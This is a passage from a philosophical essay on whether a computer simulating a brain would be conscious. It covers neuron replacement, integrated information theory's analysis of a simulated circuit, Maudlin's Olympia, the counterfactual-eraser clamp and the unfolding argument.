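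*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* treats choosing the relevant causal powers as an empirical task that scientists carry out whenever they build a model. That works well for a forest fire or a heart, where they can check the result. Suppose surgeons replaced part of someone's visual cortex with chips that ignored nitric oxide. If the patient said the room looked dimmer, that would be evidence that the gas matters. But if the patient said everything looked the same, a functionalist would conclude that the gas is irrelevant, while a biological naturalist could say that the patient would have said this whatever they were experiencing. Chalmers himself says his switch experiment would be pointless to run, because we already know that the person would report no change.

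Each side can therefore make its view true by how it defines a neuron's relevant roles. Functionalists can count only the roles that affect behaviour and judgement, in which case chemistry matters only through its effects on these. If their opponents count everything a neuron does, only something very like a neuron will qualify as a replacement.

Chalmers's arguments give some support to the functionalist's choice. Suppose some chemical process affected experience without making any difference to what a person would say, do or judge. Then changing the process could make the person's experience differ greatly from what they sincerely and rationally believed about it. If that can't happen, no such process exists, and a replacement can safely leave out anything that makes no difference to behaviour or judgement. Seth cites Block's older charge that the replacement argument assumes what it sets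 out to prove. According to the blog post, Block no longer thinks so. The charge seems mistaken, because Chalmers starts from a claim about how well people know their own experiences, which someone could accept without any view about silicon.

But all the evidence for that claim comes from living brains whose neurons haven't been replaced. People with healthy brains are usually right about whether they have a headache, which is some reason to expect Joe to be right about his. But Joe's brain is half silicon, and part of the question the argument was meant to settle is whether that affects how well he knows his own experiences. The two thought experiments make it harder to hold that material matters in itself, because anyone who does must accept Joe's mistakes, a sudden disappearance of experience or Mogensen's indeterminacy, but they don't rule that view out.

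Even a successful replacement would leave a brain of 86 billion separate chips, each connected to the same neighbours as the neuron it replaced. An ordinary computer running a brain simulation has no such parts. Chalmers tries to extend the replacement argument to such a computer by imagining a tiny person in place of each neuron. These people gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does all the work by reading and changing the records. Chalmers thinks the experience would survive, though the last worker wouldn't share it, provided that the marks on paper kept the same causal organization.

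## A small circuit and the computer that simulates it

An ordinary computer works much like the last worker in Chalmers's story, with the processor corresponding to the worker and memory to the written records. We can see how much of a brain's causal structure such a machine keeps by following neuron A's influence on neuron B, first in a brain and then in a computer.

### From A to B

When A fires in the brain, a spike travels along A's output fibre to its synapses with B. There the spike lets calcium into the fibre, and the calcium makes A release a chemical into a gap about 20 nanometres wide. The chemical binds to receptors on B, ions flow in, and B's voltage rises. No third cell has to carry the signal across. Other pairs of neurons can signal at the same time through their own synapses.

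Now suppose a program simulates A and B with the fly model's numbers. A has 100 synapses onto B, each worth 0.275 millivolts, so the program stores a weight of 27.5 for the connection. A has just fired, so its stored value is 1. Other neurons have already brought B's stored input to 4. A stored-program computer, which keeps both its instructions and its data in memory, then does the following:

1. The processor copies A's value, 1, from memory into a register, a small store inside the processor.
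2. It copies the weight, 27.5, into another register.
3. Its multiplying circuit multiplies the two and gets 27.5.
4. It copies B's value, 4, from memory, and its adding circuit gets 31.5.
5. It writes 31.5 into the place in memory that held B's 4.

A clock, a circuit that sends out a regular pulse, sets the pace of these steps. The processor must also fetch the instructions for them from memory. When it has finished with one pair of neurons, it uses the same multiplier and adder for the next pair. If each synapse took a billionth of a second, one processor would need half a second to go once through the half a billion synapses in Izhikevich and Edelman's simulation.

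The memory cells that hold A's value and B's value never act on each other directly. If the processor stopped, A's value would make no difference to B's, even if the cells were side by side on the chip. The shared parts also make the computer vulnerable in ways a brain isn't. A fault in the multiplier would disturb every connection in the simulation at once, and changing one stored instruction from "add" to "subtract" could turn every excitatory synapse into an inhibitory one.

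### Does A still act on B?

In *Are We Sims?*, the philosopher Claus Beisbart (2014) argues that differences like these matter. He is replying to Nick Bostrom, who argues that we may well be living in a computer simulation and assumes that a computer simulating a brain in enough detail would be conscious. Beisbart grants for the sake of argument that consciousness depends on structure and not on material, but he denies that the computer has the right structure.

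He agrees that each state of the whole computer, at the moments when it has finished a step, corresponds to a state of the whole brain, and that the states come in the right order. But the parts of the computer don't interact as the parts of the brain do. In his example, a program simulates many particles attracting one another. A particle's position depends on where all the others were a moment ago and on the forces they exerted. The register that holds this position changes because of a few other registers, such as the two whose numbers the processor has just added. The stored program also helps to cause the change, and nothing among the particles corresponds to it.

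A functionalist can reply with the interventionist test. If a technician changes A's stored value from 1 to 0 just before the first step, B's stored value ends up as 4 instead of 31.5. So A's value is a cause of B's, and a physical cause, since both values are patterns of charge. The influence passes through a multiplier and an adder, but influence in the brain also passes through intermediaries, such as calcium, a transmitter and a receptor. The intermediary can also be shared, just as two people playing chess by post affect each other's moves even if every letter goes through the same sorting office.

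Beisbart also points out that a program may store the same variable in different places at different times, so there may be no fixed part of the computer that corresponds to A. This seems less serious, because a machine that moves A's value around has to use some record of where it is now to continue the simulation. "The place that currently holds A's value" is therefore a description that matters to how the machine runs, not one invented afterwards.

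His other argument is that, at the level of transistors and registers, a computer simulating a brain does much the same thing as one simulating a galaxy, so it would be strange if only the first were conscious. We could pick out exactly those hardware states that correspond to conscious brain states, but they would be a jumble with no simple physical property in common, and he doubts that consciousness could depend on belonging to it. The functionalist will say that these states share a pattern in how the stored values depend on one another. A technician could discover that pattern by overwriting the values one at a time, and would find a different pattern in the galaxy program.

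The example of the postal chess players shows that A can act on B through shared machinery, but not that the machinery is irrelevant to consciousness. Beisbart compares neurons with the hardware's own parts, while the functionalist compares them with stored values. The interventionist test doesn't determine which description to use, just as it didn't for the single simulated neuron.

### Power over itself

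Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, has a rule for choosing between such descriptions. The theory identifies consciousness with a certain structure of causes and effects. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, this structure requires physical integration, not just functional integration.

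IIT starts with experience and infers what a physical system would have to be like to account for it. Its axioms are five properties that every experience is supposed to have: it exists for the one who has it, it is this particular experience and no other, it is a single whole, it has definite limits, and it has a structure. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, illustrate the wholeness with the word HONEYMOON on a blank page. Seeing it is not the same as seeing HONEY on the left plus seeing MOON on the right. Each axiom has a matching requirement on physical systems, called a postulate.

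The first requirement is that the system has causal power over itself. Its present state must affect its next state and must have been affected by its earlier one. A lamp's power to light a room doesn't count, because the room isn't part of the lamp. The power can go unused, like that of the sugar lump that could dissolve but stays in the bowl. IIT implies that silent neurons contribute to experience as long as they could have fired, but stop contributing if a drug makes them unable to fire, even though they are silent in both cases.

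The system must also be irreducible, meaning that its power over itself is greater than that of its parts taken separately. In IIT, a number called φ (phi) measures how much of this power is lost when connections within the system are cut in the least damaging way. If φ is zero, the system is two or more separate things.

Two units are enough to show how the test works. Suppose A and B can each be on or off, and at every tick each takes the state that the other had one tick earlier. A is now on and B is off, so at the next tick A will be off and B on, with probability 1. Cut the connection from A to B, and give B random noise in its place. A will still be off, but B is now equally likely to be on or off. The probability of the state that the uncut pair would have reached has dropped from 1 to 1/2, and the loss is

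log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit

Cutting the connection from B to A also costs one bit. So does either cut if we reason backwards, from the present state to the one before. Every cut costs something, so the pair is irreducible, with a φ of 1 bit on this simplified measure. (IIT's own formula also weighs different kinds of cut against one another.)

If we remove the connection from B to A and let a switch outside the system control A, A still acts on B, but B no longer affects A. A cut in the direction from B to A therefore changes nothing, and φ is zero. If we instead keep the original pair and add a third unit, C, that copies A but affects neither A nor B, the three units together also have a φ of zero, while A and B on their own still have a φ of 1.

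If C had a weak effect on A, the three together might have a φ above zero but below that of the pair. IIT then applies a rule called exclusion, under which only the system with the highest φ among overlapping systems counts as a complex. The same rule determines how large the units are and how long a tick lasts. In the 2015 version of *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, Tononi and Koch describe five small groups of units that each have a φ of 0.19, while the larger system they form has a φ of 0.03. Each small group is therefore a complex, and the larger system is not. For the same reason, two people in conversation each have their own experience, but the pair does not have an additional one.

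After finding a complex, the next step in IIT is to work out the causes and effects of each unit and combination of units within it, and how these overlap. Adding up the values for all the causes, effects and overlaps gives a second number, written with a capital Φ, which is supposed to be the amount of consciousness. The structure they form is supposed to be what the experience is like.

By these rules, the two units that copy each other have a trace of experience. Tononi and Koch accept this kind of result. They say even a circuit with one light sensor and one memory element could have a very small amount of experience, which they compare to the little heat left in matter one degree above absolute zero.

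### Four units and 117

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024; last revised March 2025) applies these rules to a small circuit and to a computer that simulates it. Several of the same researchers describe the result again in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025).

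The circuit has four units, P, Q, R and S, which are each on or off and affect one another. Together they have 16 possible states, so a 16-row table can record which state follows each one. The computer has 117 units. Four of them, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the present state of the simulation. Others hold the program, which encodes the circuit's table. A multiplexer uses the present state to select the right entries from the program, and a buffer holds the result until the clock triggers the update to the present state. The computer needs eight ticks for each tick of the circuit. Viewed only at every eighth tick, P′, Q′, R′ and S′ go through exactly the same states as P, Q, R and S.

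| | The circuit | The computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Ticks for each step of the circuit | 1 | 8 |
| Is the whole thing one complex? | Yes | No, its φ is 0 |
| What IIT finds | One complex, with a high Φ for its size | 24 small complexes, each with a Φ of 6 or less |

The circuit and the computer do the same thing, but according to IIT the circuit is a very small conscious subject and the computer as a whole is not one. Tononi, who worked on both papers, also discusses the example in *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022), an essay on free will that calls the computer an aggregate of "dust". The pieces of the computer that have some φ of their own include memory registers and the clock.

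Marshall and colleagues say that the computer doesn't get the circuit's causal structure at any coarser grain either. Coarser grains are relevant because a brain examined atom by atom might not look like one thing. IIT allows larger units, made of several small ones and observed over several ticks, so someone could propose four large units built around P′, Q′, R′ and S′ and observed at every eighth tick. One reason the computer doesn't get the circuit's structure this way is that the groups of parts that qualify as units under IIT don't correspond to what the computer is calculating. Another is that influences have to pass through bottlenecks, such as the multiplexer, which prevent a complex with a high Φ.

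A group of parts qualifies as a unit only if it is itself irreducible. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) says that real neurons in the brain probably meet this condition but that the "virtual" neurons in a computer program do not. The parts of a living cell act on one another directly. A simulated neuron is a few numbers, such as a voltage and an input, and one number affects another only when the processor fetches both.

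The researchers also replaced the target circuit with one whose four units followed Rule 110, in which each unit's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The new circuit had a very different causal structure. The computer needed a new program to simulate it, but the computer's causal structure stayed much the same, a collection of small, simple complexes. Loading a program changes which memory cells are on and which are off, but it doesn't add any wires, and the new simulation still runs through the same multiplexer at the pace set by the same clock.

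This calculation is about what IIT implies, so its conclusions about consciousness are only as reliable as IIT. It does show that a precise theory can imply a difference between a simulation and its target without mentioning carbon, cells or life. Marshall and colleagues say that the architecture can be extended to simulate a system of any size, and that the bottlenecks would remain. If so, IIT would also imply that an ordinary computer running a perfect simulation of a human brain would not have that brain's experience. They leave open whether other hardware, including chips built more like brains, might do better.

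### The simulated star

Tononi and Koch had reached the same conclusion in 2015 without a worked example. They compare consciousness to mass, which bends space-time. A computer simulating a giant star does not bend the space-time around it as the star would. In the same way, they say, a computer simulating a conscious brain will not be conscious.

This resembles Searle's storm, but it has the advantage that Tononi and Koch, unlike Searle, say which physical property the computer lacks. They add that the computer is just as real as the brain, so we have to examine its physical parts before deciding. In 2015 they only "suspect" that it would break up into many tiny complexes, because each transistor connects to few others and because the computer's causes and effects are strongest at the very short time scale of its clock.

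A computer bends space-time very slightly because it has mass, and by the same amount whether it is simulating a star or a teapot. Similarly, according to IIT, the computer has some small complexes, which are about the same whatever the program simulates. But comparing a simulated brain to a simulated star doesn't show that consciousness is like mass, just as comparing it to a simulated storm doesn't show that consciousness is like wetness.

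Tononi and colleagues make the stronger claim that the computer doesn't exist for itself, and so cannot cause anything. This doesn't contradict what the technician sees when changing A's value changes B's, because Tononi and colleagues use "cause" in a special sense. They also deny that a rock causes anything when it rolls down a hill and crushes an empty car, since neither the rock nor the car is a complex, but they allow people to keep saying that the rock crushed the car. In that ordinary sense, the claim that A's stored value causes B's is compatible with IIT.

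### How much depends on the rules

The case against the computer depends on IIT's rule about units. Suppose we ignored the rule and treated P′, Q′, R′ and S′ as four units, with everything else in the computer as background. At every eighth tick they would depend on one another just as P, Q, R and S do. Replacing the simulated influence of P on Q with noise would disrupt the simulation in the same way that replacing the real influence would disrupt the circuit, so described this way, the simulation would be as irreducible as the circuit.

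Marshall and colleagues justify IIT's rule by saying that it stops anyone from building a thing with power over itself out of parts that have no such power. The rule also means that an observer can't make a computer conscious by choosing a convenient way to group its parts. That is an attraction, because critics such as Lerchner complain that computation depends on an observer's interpretation. However, a functionalist can accept that experience is a single whole without accepting that each unit of its physical basis must be a whole too. The axioms describe experience, and people can reasonably reject the step from them to a rule about registers.

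The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that, under IIT's rules, a large enough circuit for decoding Reed–Solomon codes, which correct errors on compact discs, would be far more conscious than a person. The circuit would do nothing that anyone would call intelligent. In his rebuttal, Tononi accepted that a large, simple grid of units could be conscious and argued that intuition is a poor guide here. If he is right, the intuition that a computer is too mechanical to be conscious can't support IIT either.

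The theory's supporters think that researchers should decide whether to trust it by testing it on people. Tononi and Koch want researchers to check it first where there is least doubt about who is conscious, and only then apply it to newborn babies, animals and machines. The best-known evidence comes from stimulating the cortex through the skull with a magnetic pulse while electrodes record the response. In a conscious person, the response spreads widely and differs from place to place. In deep sleep or under a general anaesthetic, it stays local or becomes the same everywhere. Researchers have used an index of the response's complexity to separate conscious from unconscious people very reliably. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons but seems to contribute almost nothing to consciousness. IIT's explanation is that the cerebellum's circuits form small modules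 that work largely on their own, so they don't make up one large complex.

These findings support the idea that consciousness in people goes with activity that is both varied and connected, but they don't test the rule about units. The index measures how compressible the recorded response is, not Φ. An accurate simulation of a conscious cortex would give an equally complex response to a simulated pulse and get the same score. According to IIT, the simulation would still not be conscious, for a reason the index doesn't measure.

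Nobody has calculated Φ for a human brain or for a commercial computer. The number of joint states doubles with every on-off unit, so the four-unit circuit has 16 and the 117-unit computer has about 1.7 × 10³⁵. There are 7 ways to divide four units into two groups, and about 8 × 10³⁴ ways to divide 117. The researchers could analyse their computer only because its bottlenecks allowed shortcuts. Marshall and colleagues note that chips built more like brains have no such bottlenecks and would need the full calculation. They propose using approximations and measuring the errors on systems small enough to calculate exactly. For now, IIT's claim that a brain has a high Φ and a laptop doesn't is an inference from how each is wired. The inference is reasonable if the theory is true, since a laptop's bottlenecks are easy to see.

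A more general objection is that no experiment could test a theory of this kind. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, says that theories based on causal structure are not falsifiable. The unfolding argument is a similar objection based on comparing circuits that behave identically.

### Tononi's twin

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan challenges IIT by adapting the thought experiment in which chips gradually replace a brain's neurons. If each chip kept its neuron's connections, the brain's physical feedback loops would survive, and Φ might still be high. So in Shanahan's version, tiny robots in the brain send each neuron's inputs by radio to an ordinary computer outside, which calculates the output and sends it back. When two connected neurons have both moved to the computer, the connection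 between them moves too. Once all the neurons have moved, a program has replaced the physical loops in the head.

Shanahan says that IIT implies a gradual loss of consciousness as Φ falls, with the person behaving normally throughout and ending up insisting that he is conscious when he isn't. IIT may imply a more abrupt change. Tononi and Koch discuss a gradual weakening of the 200 million fibres that join the two halves of the brain. They predict that at some point a tiny further change would suddenly split one experience into two, because the Φ of the whole would have dropped below that of each half. Replacement could have similarly sudden effects, since at some point a different set of parts would qualify under the exclusion rule. Chalmers thought it very unlikely that experience would jump like this, but IIT provides a reason why it might and a way to identify where.

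Shanahan then supposes that the person is Tononi, and that nobody has told him. His digital twin keeps defending IIT and saying that he is certain of his own consciousness. One day he learns from a scan of his head that all his neurons are inactive. He could refuse to believe the scan, admit that he isn't conscious, or give up his objection to functionalism. Shanahan thinks he would give up the objection. The living Tononi would have to say that his twin was mistaken about being conscious, the one thing he had called certain.

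Shanahan also imagines offering the living Tononi $10,000 to become the simulation for a while, be tortured, and have the memory wiped before his own neurons take over again. If the simulation feels nothing, Tononi would earn the money without suffering, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would accept. He is probably right, but a refusal would prove little, because someone who was 95 per cent sure of IIT would still face a one in twenty chance of being tortured, and $10,000 is not much compensation for that risk.

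His best argument is about self-knowledge. People say they are conscious because certain neurons fire, not because they have measured their own Φ, and the twin says it because the simulated neurons fire in the same order. By the interventionist test, moving the neurons to the computer changes Φ a great deal but doesn't change the words. So a high Φ seems to play no part in producing the claim, and it is hard to see why Tononi is entitled to his certainty if the twin is not.

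The essay on free will provides the basis for an answer, although it doesn't mention Shanahan. According to IIT, an experience is the causal structure of the firing neurons rather than something extra, so when a living person says "I am in pain", the pain causes the words. In the twin, something else causes the same words. This is coherent, and it doesn't show that pain never causes the words, just as a short circuit ringing a doorbell doesn't show that visitors never ring doorbells.

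But someone indoors who hears the bell can't tell from the sound which of the two it was. Tononi and Koch think that behaviour is a good first guide to consciousness in people and animals, because evolution favoured brains with a high Φ. They cite simulated creatures that evolved over 60,000 generations to find their way through mazes. The better the creatures did, the more integrated information their simulated brains had. For machines, they say, we have to look at the circuits. If IIT is correct, that gives an outside investigator a way to check. It doesn't help the twin, because before the scan he would have felt just as sure, or at least said he did, whichever kind of brain he had.

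## Recordings, lookup tables and unfolded circuits

Tononi's imagined twin says whatever Tononi would say, but different machinery produces the words. Philosophers and scientists have described other systems that match a brain's behaviour, or even its activity, but work differently inside. Comparing them with a brain can show what a system needs to have the same causal structure.

A recording is the easiest case to judge. Suppose someone stored the voltage of every neuron in a person's brain during a toothache and played the numbers back. The recording would go through the right states in the right order, but like the film of the staircase lamp, it would do so whatever happened to the tooth. A computational functionalist can deny that the recording is in pain, because it lacks the counterfactuals that a computation needs. In *Computation and Consciousness*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin (1989)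 imagined adding those counterfactuals to a recording without changing anything it does.

### Olympia

Maudlin starts with Klara, a clockwork computer running a program that is supposed to produce a toothache. Klara's memory is a row of water troughs, each full for 1 or empty for 0. At each step the machine lowers a float into a trough to read it, fills or drains the trough if the program requires, moves its gears to a new position and goes on to another trough.

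Someone runs this program once from one starting arrangement of water, notes which trough Klara uses at each step, and puts the troughs in a row in that order. If Klara uses a trough twice, they add a second trough at the later position and join the two with a pipe so that their water levels always match. Klara can then repeat this run by working along the row from left to right.

A much simpler machine could do the same things to the water as Klara did. An arm with a hose travels along the row of troughs, filling one, knocking the plug out of another and leaving a third alone. The arm would make these movements whatever the troughs contained, so it is a kind of recording. Maudlin says a computational functionalist has to deny that the arm is conscious, since otherwise a trivial computation would be enough for consciousness.

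He then restores the counterfactuals. Beside each trough stands a copy of Klara, with its gears in the position they had at that step and a block of wood jamming them. A chain joins the block to a float in the trough. A latch holds the float at the water level from the original run and releases it when the arm arrives. If the water is at that level, the float stays still and the arm carries on. If not, the float moves and the chain pulls out the block, so the arm stops and that copy of Klara takes over. Suppose the original run began with the first three troughs full, empty and full, and someone now starts with all three full. The first float stays still, the second rises, and the second copy of Klara carries out the rest of the run.

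Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia, after an automaton in a story by E. T. A. Hoffmann. Olympia does what the program requires for every arrangement of water, so it seems to implement the program. On the original run, no block moves and every copy of Klara stands still. The computational functionalist seems to be saying that the arm has a toothache when it travels past these motionless copies, but feels nothing without them.

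Maudlin thinks this can't be right, because he holds that what someone experiences at a given time depends only on the physical activity going on at that time. He calls this the supervenience thesis. If it's true, an object that takes no part in that activity can't affect the experience.

Two small changes make the difficulty worse. Suppose someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each jammed copy, without letting it touch them. The gears would now catch on the metal if a block came out, so Olympia no longer has the right counterfactuals and should no longer have a toothache. Or suppose the chains slowly rust. Once they are too weak to pull out a block, the toothache should be gone, though the arm and the water behave as before.

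The same reasoning applies to brains. Suppose two scans of one person's brain show the same neurons firing at the same times, but between the scans someone cut a synapse that carried no signal during either one. Researchers would conclude that the person had the same experience both times. Maudlin says a computational functionalist would have to allow that the person might have been unconscious the second time.

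Unlike Searle's argument, Maudlin's does not rely on how odd the materials are. It allows for a conscious silicon brain, and Maudlin says that, for all he knows, water troughs and hoses could have toothaches. He denies only that running a program could be enough for consciousness.

### Does Olympia run the program?

A computational functionalist could give up the supervenience thesis. IIT also conflicts with that thesis, because it claims that silent neurons can contribute to consciousness. But the functionalist would then have to explain how a piece of metal that touches nothing can prevent a system from having a toothache.

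It seems better to deny that Olympia executes the program on the original run. In his 1991 reply to Maudlin, the philosopher Eric Barnes looked at what causes each step of a computation. In Klara, the water level in one trough helps to cause the next position of the gears. In Olympia, a motor drives the arm from the second trough to the third. The water would have made a difference only by setting off a different machine.

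A similar case is a performer who mimes to a recorded song while a singer waits backstage, ready to take over if anyone in the audience asks for a different song. If nobody asks, there is no live singing that evening, even though the audience would have heard any song they requested.

Klein (2008) describes a general problem in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*. Consciousness, he says, depends on activity, whereas computation seems to depend on structure, including unused structure. He proposes a theory of implementation based on dispositions, meaning what things would do in various circumstances because of how they are. On this theory, the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material doing the computing, so it doesn't require unused structure.

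On this account, Olympia isn't computing the toothache program on the original run, because the arm lacks the right dispositions and the jammed copies of Klara have them but aren't exercising them. Hanging metal between the gears therefore doesn't stop a toothache, since there wasn't one. The functionalist can also agree with Maudlin about the cut synapse, because the neurons that fired exercised the same dispositions during both scans. In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle replies similarly that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations.

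This is a good answer, but it requires a stricter definition of implementation. The parts that carry out the actual steps must also be the parts that would have responded differently if the input had been different. It is not enough for the system's states to match those of the computation for every relevant input.

### A clamp that passes no current

Olympia is imaginary, but neuroscientists have a device that could treat real neurons in a similar way. Gidon, Aru and Larkum used NEURON, a program for modelling nerve cells, to simulate its use in *Does neural computation feel like something?* (*Frontiers in Neuroscience*, 2025).

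Their artificial subject has a light sensor, two input nodes and a ring of five neurons, labelled a to e. Each neuron receives signals from the three before it. Green light switches on both input nodes, which make a and b fire, and together a and b set off the other three. Red light makes only b fire, and blue light makes only a fire. Neither neuron can set off the rest on its own.

The researchers recorded the voltages of all five neurons under green light, then played the recording back into the same neurons through a simulated voltage clamp. Unlike the dynamic clamp, a voltage clamp compares the cell's voltage with a target voltage and injects whatever current is needed to remove the difference.

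With no light, the clamp supplied the current that would have come from the input nodes, and all five neurons fired as they had under green light. With red light, it supplied the missing input to a but passed no current into b, which was already receiving its input. With green light, it passed no current at all, because every neuron's activity already matched the recording.

In this last case, the neurons trigger one another as they would with the clamp off. But if the light had been red, the clamp would have forced them through the green pattern. Gidon and colleagues call the clamp a counterfactual eraser because it removes everything else the network could have done, which they say reduces the original computation to a single fixed sequence. If the subject's experience depended on that computation, switching on a device that does nothing to the neurons could change or end the experience.

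Gidon and colleagues use the five neurons to represent whatever computation a functionalist thinks is enough for consciousness. They don't claim that five neurons are conscious. They conclude that neural activity and computational structure can be separated, and they regard this as a challenge to the idea that consciousness arises from computation in brains or machines.

The simulation adds little evidence for this. It has no random noise once the input is fixed, so the same light produces the same voltages and the clamp has nothing to correct. A living brain is noisy, and Gidon and colleagues say the clamp would have to cancel the new noise and put back the recorded noise. It would then pass current all the time, so the strict paradox arises only in systems that can repeat themselves exactly, such as digital simulations.

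A functionalist can answer much as Klein answers Maudlin. With green light and the clamp on, each neuron still has and exercises its own dispositions. Take neuron c, which fires because a and b have fired. If someone silenced a, the clamp would make c fire anyway, so by the simplest interventionist test a's firing makes no difference to c. But backups can hide a cause in this way, so interventionists hold the backup fixed at what it actually did. The clamp passed no current, and if we hold its current at zero and silence a, c stays silent too. So a's firing helped cause c's, and the functionalist can say that the computation, and any experience that goes with it, is still there.

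Gidon and colleagues mention a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt that supports this answer, though they don't use it that way. Jones decides to do something immoral. A device in his brain, which he doesn't know about, would make him do it if he changed his mind, but he doesn't, so the device never acts. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is responsible even though he couldn't have done otherwise, because responsibility depends on how the act came about.

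Gidon and colleagues anticipate the functionalist's answer, arguing that the clamp is part of the system's functional organization because changing the light would immediately reveal that the system cannot enter other states. That is true of the neurons and clamp together. But the functionalist's answer requires treating the neurons alone as the system and the clamp as external, and Gidon and colleagues give no strong reason against this.

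They themselves suggest that experience may depend on natural counterfactuals, such as how brain tissue would respond to a change in temperature or acidity, and they say that nobody can erase these without changing the brain itself. But imagine a thermostat that would correct any change in the brain's temperature but never has to. It erases the brain's response to such a change in the same sense that the clamp erases the response to red light. If the brain keeps its natural dispositions despite the thermostat, then the neurons also keep their computational dispositions despite the clamp.

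### The unfolding argument

Unlike the clamp, which leaves the connections between neurons in place, unfolding replaces them while keeping the network's behaviour. In a recurrent network, signals can travel in loops, so a neuron can affect others that later affect it. In a feedforward network, signals travel only one way. An engineer can unfold a recurrent network into a feedforward one by building a copy of it for each moment. Where neuron B would have sent a signal back to neuron A, it now sends the signal forward to A in the next copy.

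Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, use this possibility against theories that identify consciousness with a kind of causal structure. They mention IIT, on which a purely feedforward system has a φ of zero, and recurrent processing theory, on which consciousness requires loops in the brain. According to established theorems, a feedforward network can approximate the behaviour of any recurrent one as closely as anyone likes. The argument runs:

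1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which it ties to what people report.
2. For any recurrent system there is a feedforward one with the same outputs for the same inputs, and the reverse.
3. No experiment can tell two such systems apart without measuring what goes on inside them.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the brain's role in consciousness is what they want to explain.
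5. So if a causal structure theory allows that the unfolded system may be conscious, it is false, and if it denies this, no experiment can test the denial.

Doerig and colleagues count stimulating the brain with electrodes or magnetic pulses as another input, so their argument still applies. In their example, a surgeon puts a feedforward implant in place of the part of a patient's brain that processes sound. The implant sends the rest of the brain the same spikes as the original tissue did, so the patient still says that the rain sounds like music. A causal structure theory might imply that the patient now hears nothing, but none of the patient's reports would confirm it.

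The argument also applies to the content of experience. An engineer could insert a recurrent network with a high φ into a feedforward one, then add layers that cancel its effect on the output. Doerig and colleagues say IIT implies that such a system could be smelling ham while it reports seeing a cat.

An unfolded brain would be far too big to build, since feedforward networks usually need many more neurons than recurrent ones to do the same job. Doerig and colleagues suggest that this is why measures related to φ are higher in people who are awake. A brain that has to fit inside a skull needs loops to process information efficiently, and it processes more information when it is awake, so loops would correlate with consciousness without constituting it.

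They think the argument doesn't affect functionalist theories, because these identify consciousness with a function, such as making information available to many parts of the brain at once, and a feedforward network could perform that function too. This protects only functionalists who think it doesn't matter how a system performs the function. Chalmers's organizational invariants depend on which parts affect which others, and unfolding changes that. If the argument is a problem for IIT, it is also a problem for Chalmers.

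Defenders of IIT reject the restriction to behaviour. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blog post about one of their replies, they think it fair to use knowledge of a person's internal structure when comparing the person with a black box. They also say that the argument assumes a functionalist or behaviourist view of consciousness.

IIT's defenders are right that science doesn't usually ignore the insides of things. If a quartz watch and a clockwork one show the same time, we can take off the backs to see which is which. But opening up a brain and its unfolded counterpart would show which one has loops, not which one has experiences. To connect loops with experience, IIT's defenders start with people, whose reports and brain structure researchers can study together, and then extend what they find to other systems. But every person who has reported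 an experience had both the loops and the behaviour, so the human evidence can't show which of them matters.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig add in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (2022) that if IIT were true, consciousness would make no difference to anything measurable, including what people say about it. We could then no longer trust reports of experience, which IIT's axioms are based on. This is close to Shanahan's argument about the twin, and IIT's defenders can answer it in the same way.

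The unfolding argument establishes that we can't tell from behaviour whether consciousness depends on causal structure, so we can't use behaviour to show that causal structure is irrelevant either. The unfolded patient would praise the rain in the same way whether or not the patient heard it.

### What a matching structure would have to match

Kanai and Ma set out conditions under which one system realizes the causal structure of another. In earlier work, they identified a system's states only by the outputs those states would lead to for every possible series of inputs. By that standard, an unfolded brain or a large enough lookup table is equivalent to the original brain. They now think this standard leaves out too much, and they also include what happens inside the system.

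The states must also belong to the system itself. Each state must make a physical difference to what happens next and respond in a regular way to interventions. The present state, together with the input and any intervention, must determine the next state. (McLean's demand for a causally closed level of description is similar.) These rules are meant to exclude states that exist only in an observer's code.

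Once both systems have such states, there must be a one-to-one translation between them, covering their states, inputs, interventions and the parts that someone could measure. The candidate then has to meet four conditions:

1. It is a real physical system whose states cause one another, so a file containing a wiring diagram doesn't qualify.
2. It moves from state to state as the brain does.
3. It would also respond as the brain would to every relevant input and intervention, in its internal parts as well as its outputs.
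4. It has counterparts for everything that belongs to the brain's relevant organization, which may include a body and surroundings.

The second condition has a simple form. If h is the translation, s a state of the brain, a an intervention and ω an input, then

h(next state of brain from s, a, ω) = next state of candidate from h(s), h(a), h(ω)

We get the same result whether the brain takes a step and we then translate its state, or we translate its state first and the candidate then takes the step.

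Kanai and Ma illustrate the conditions with a system of two variables, x and y, which are each 0 or 1. There is one input, u, and the output is x. At every step

next x = y

next y = x XOR u

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two values is 1, which is the rule the staircase lamp follows. Suppose x and y both start at 0, and the input is 1 at first and 0 afterwards. The last column shows what happens if someone clamps y at 0.

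| Time | Input | x and y, no clamp | x and y, with y clamped at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without the clamp, the input changes y after one step and x after two. If the input then stays at 0, the 1 keeps passing between x and y, so the system keeps a record that the input was once 1. With the clamp on, the 1 never reaches y, and x is still 0 at the second step.

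A recurrent machine can meet the conditions with one memory cell for x and another for y, both updated at each step. Clamping its y cell at 0 gives the last column of the table.

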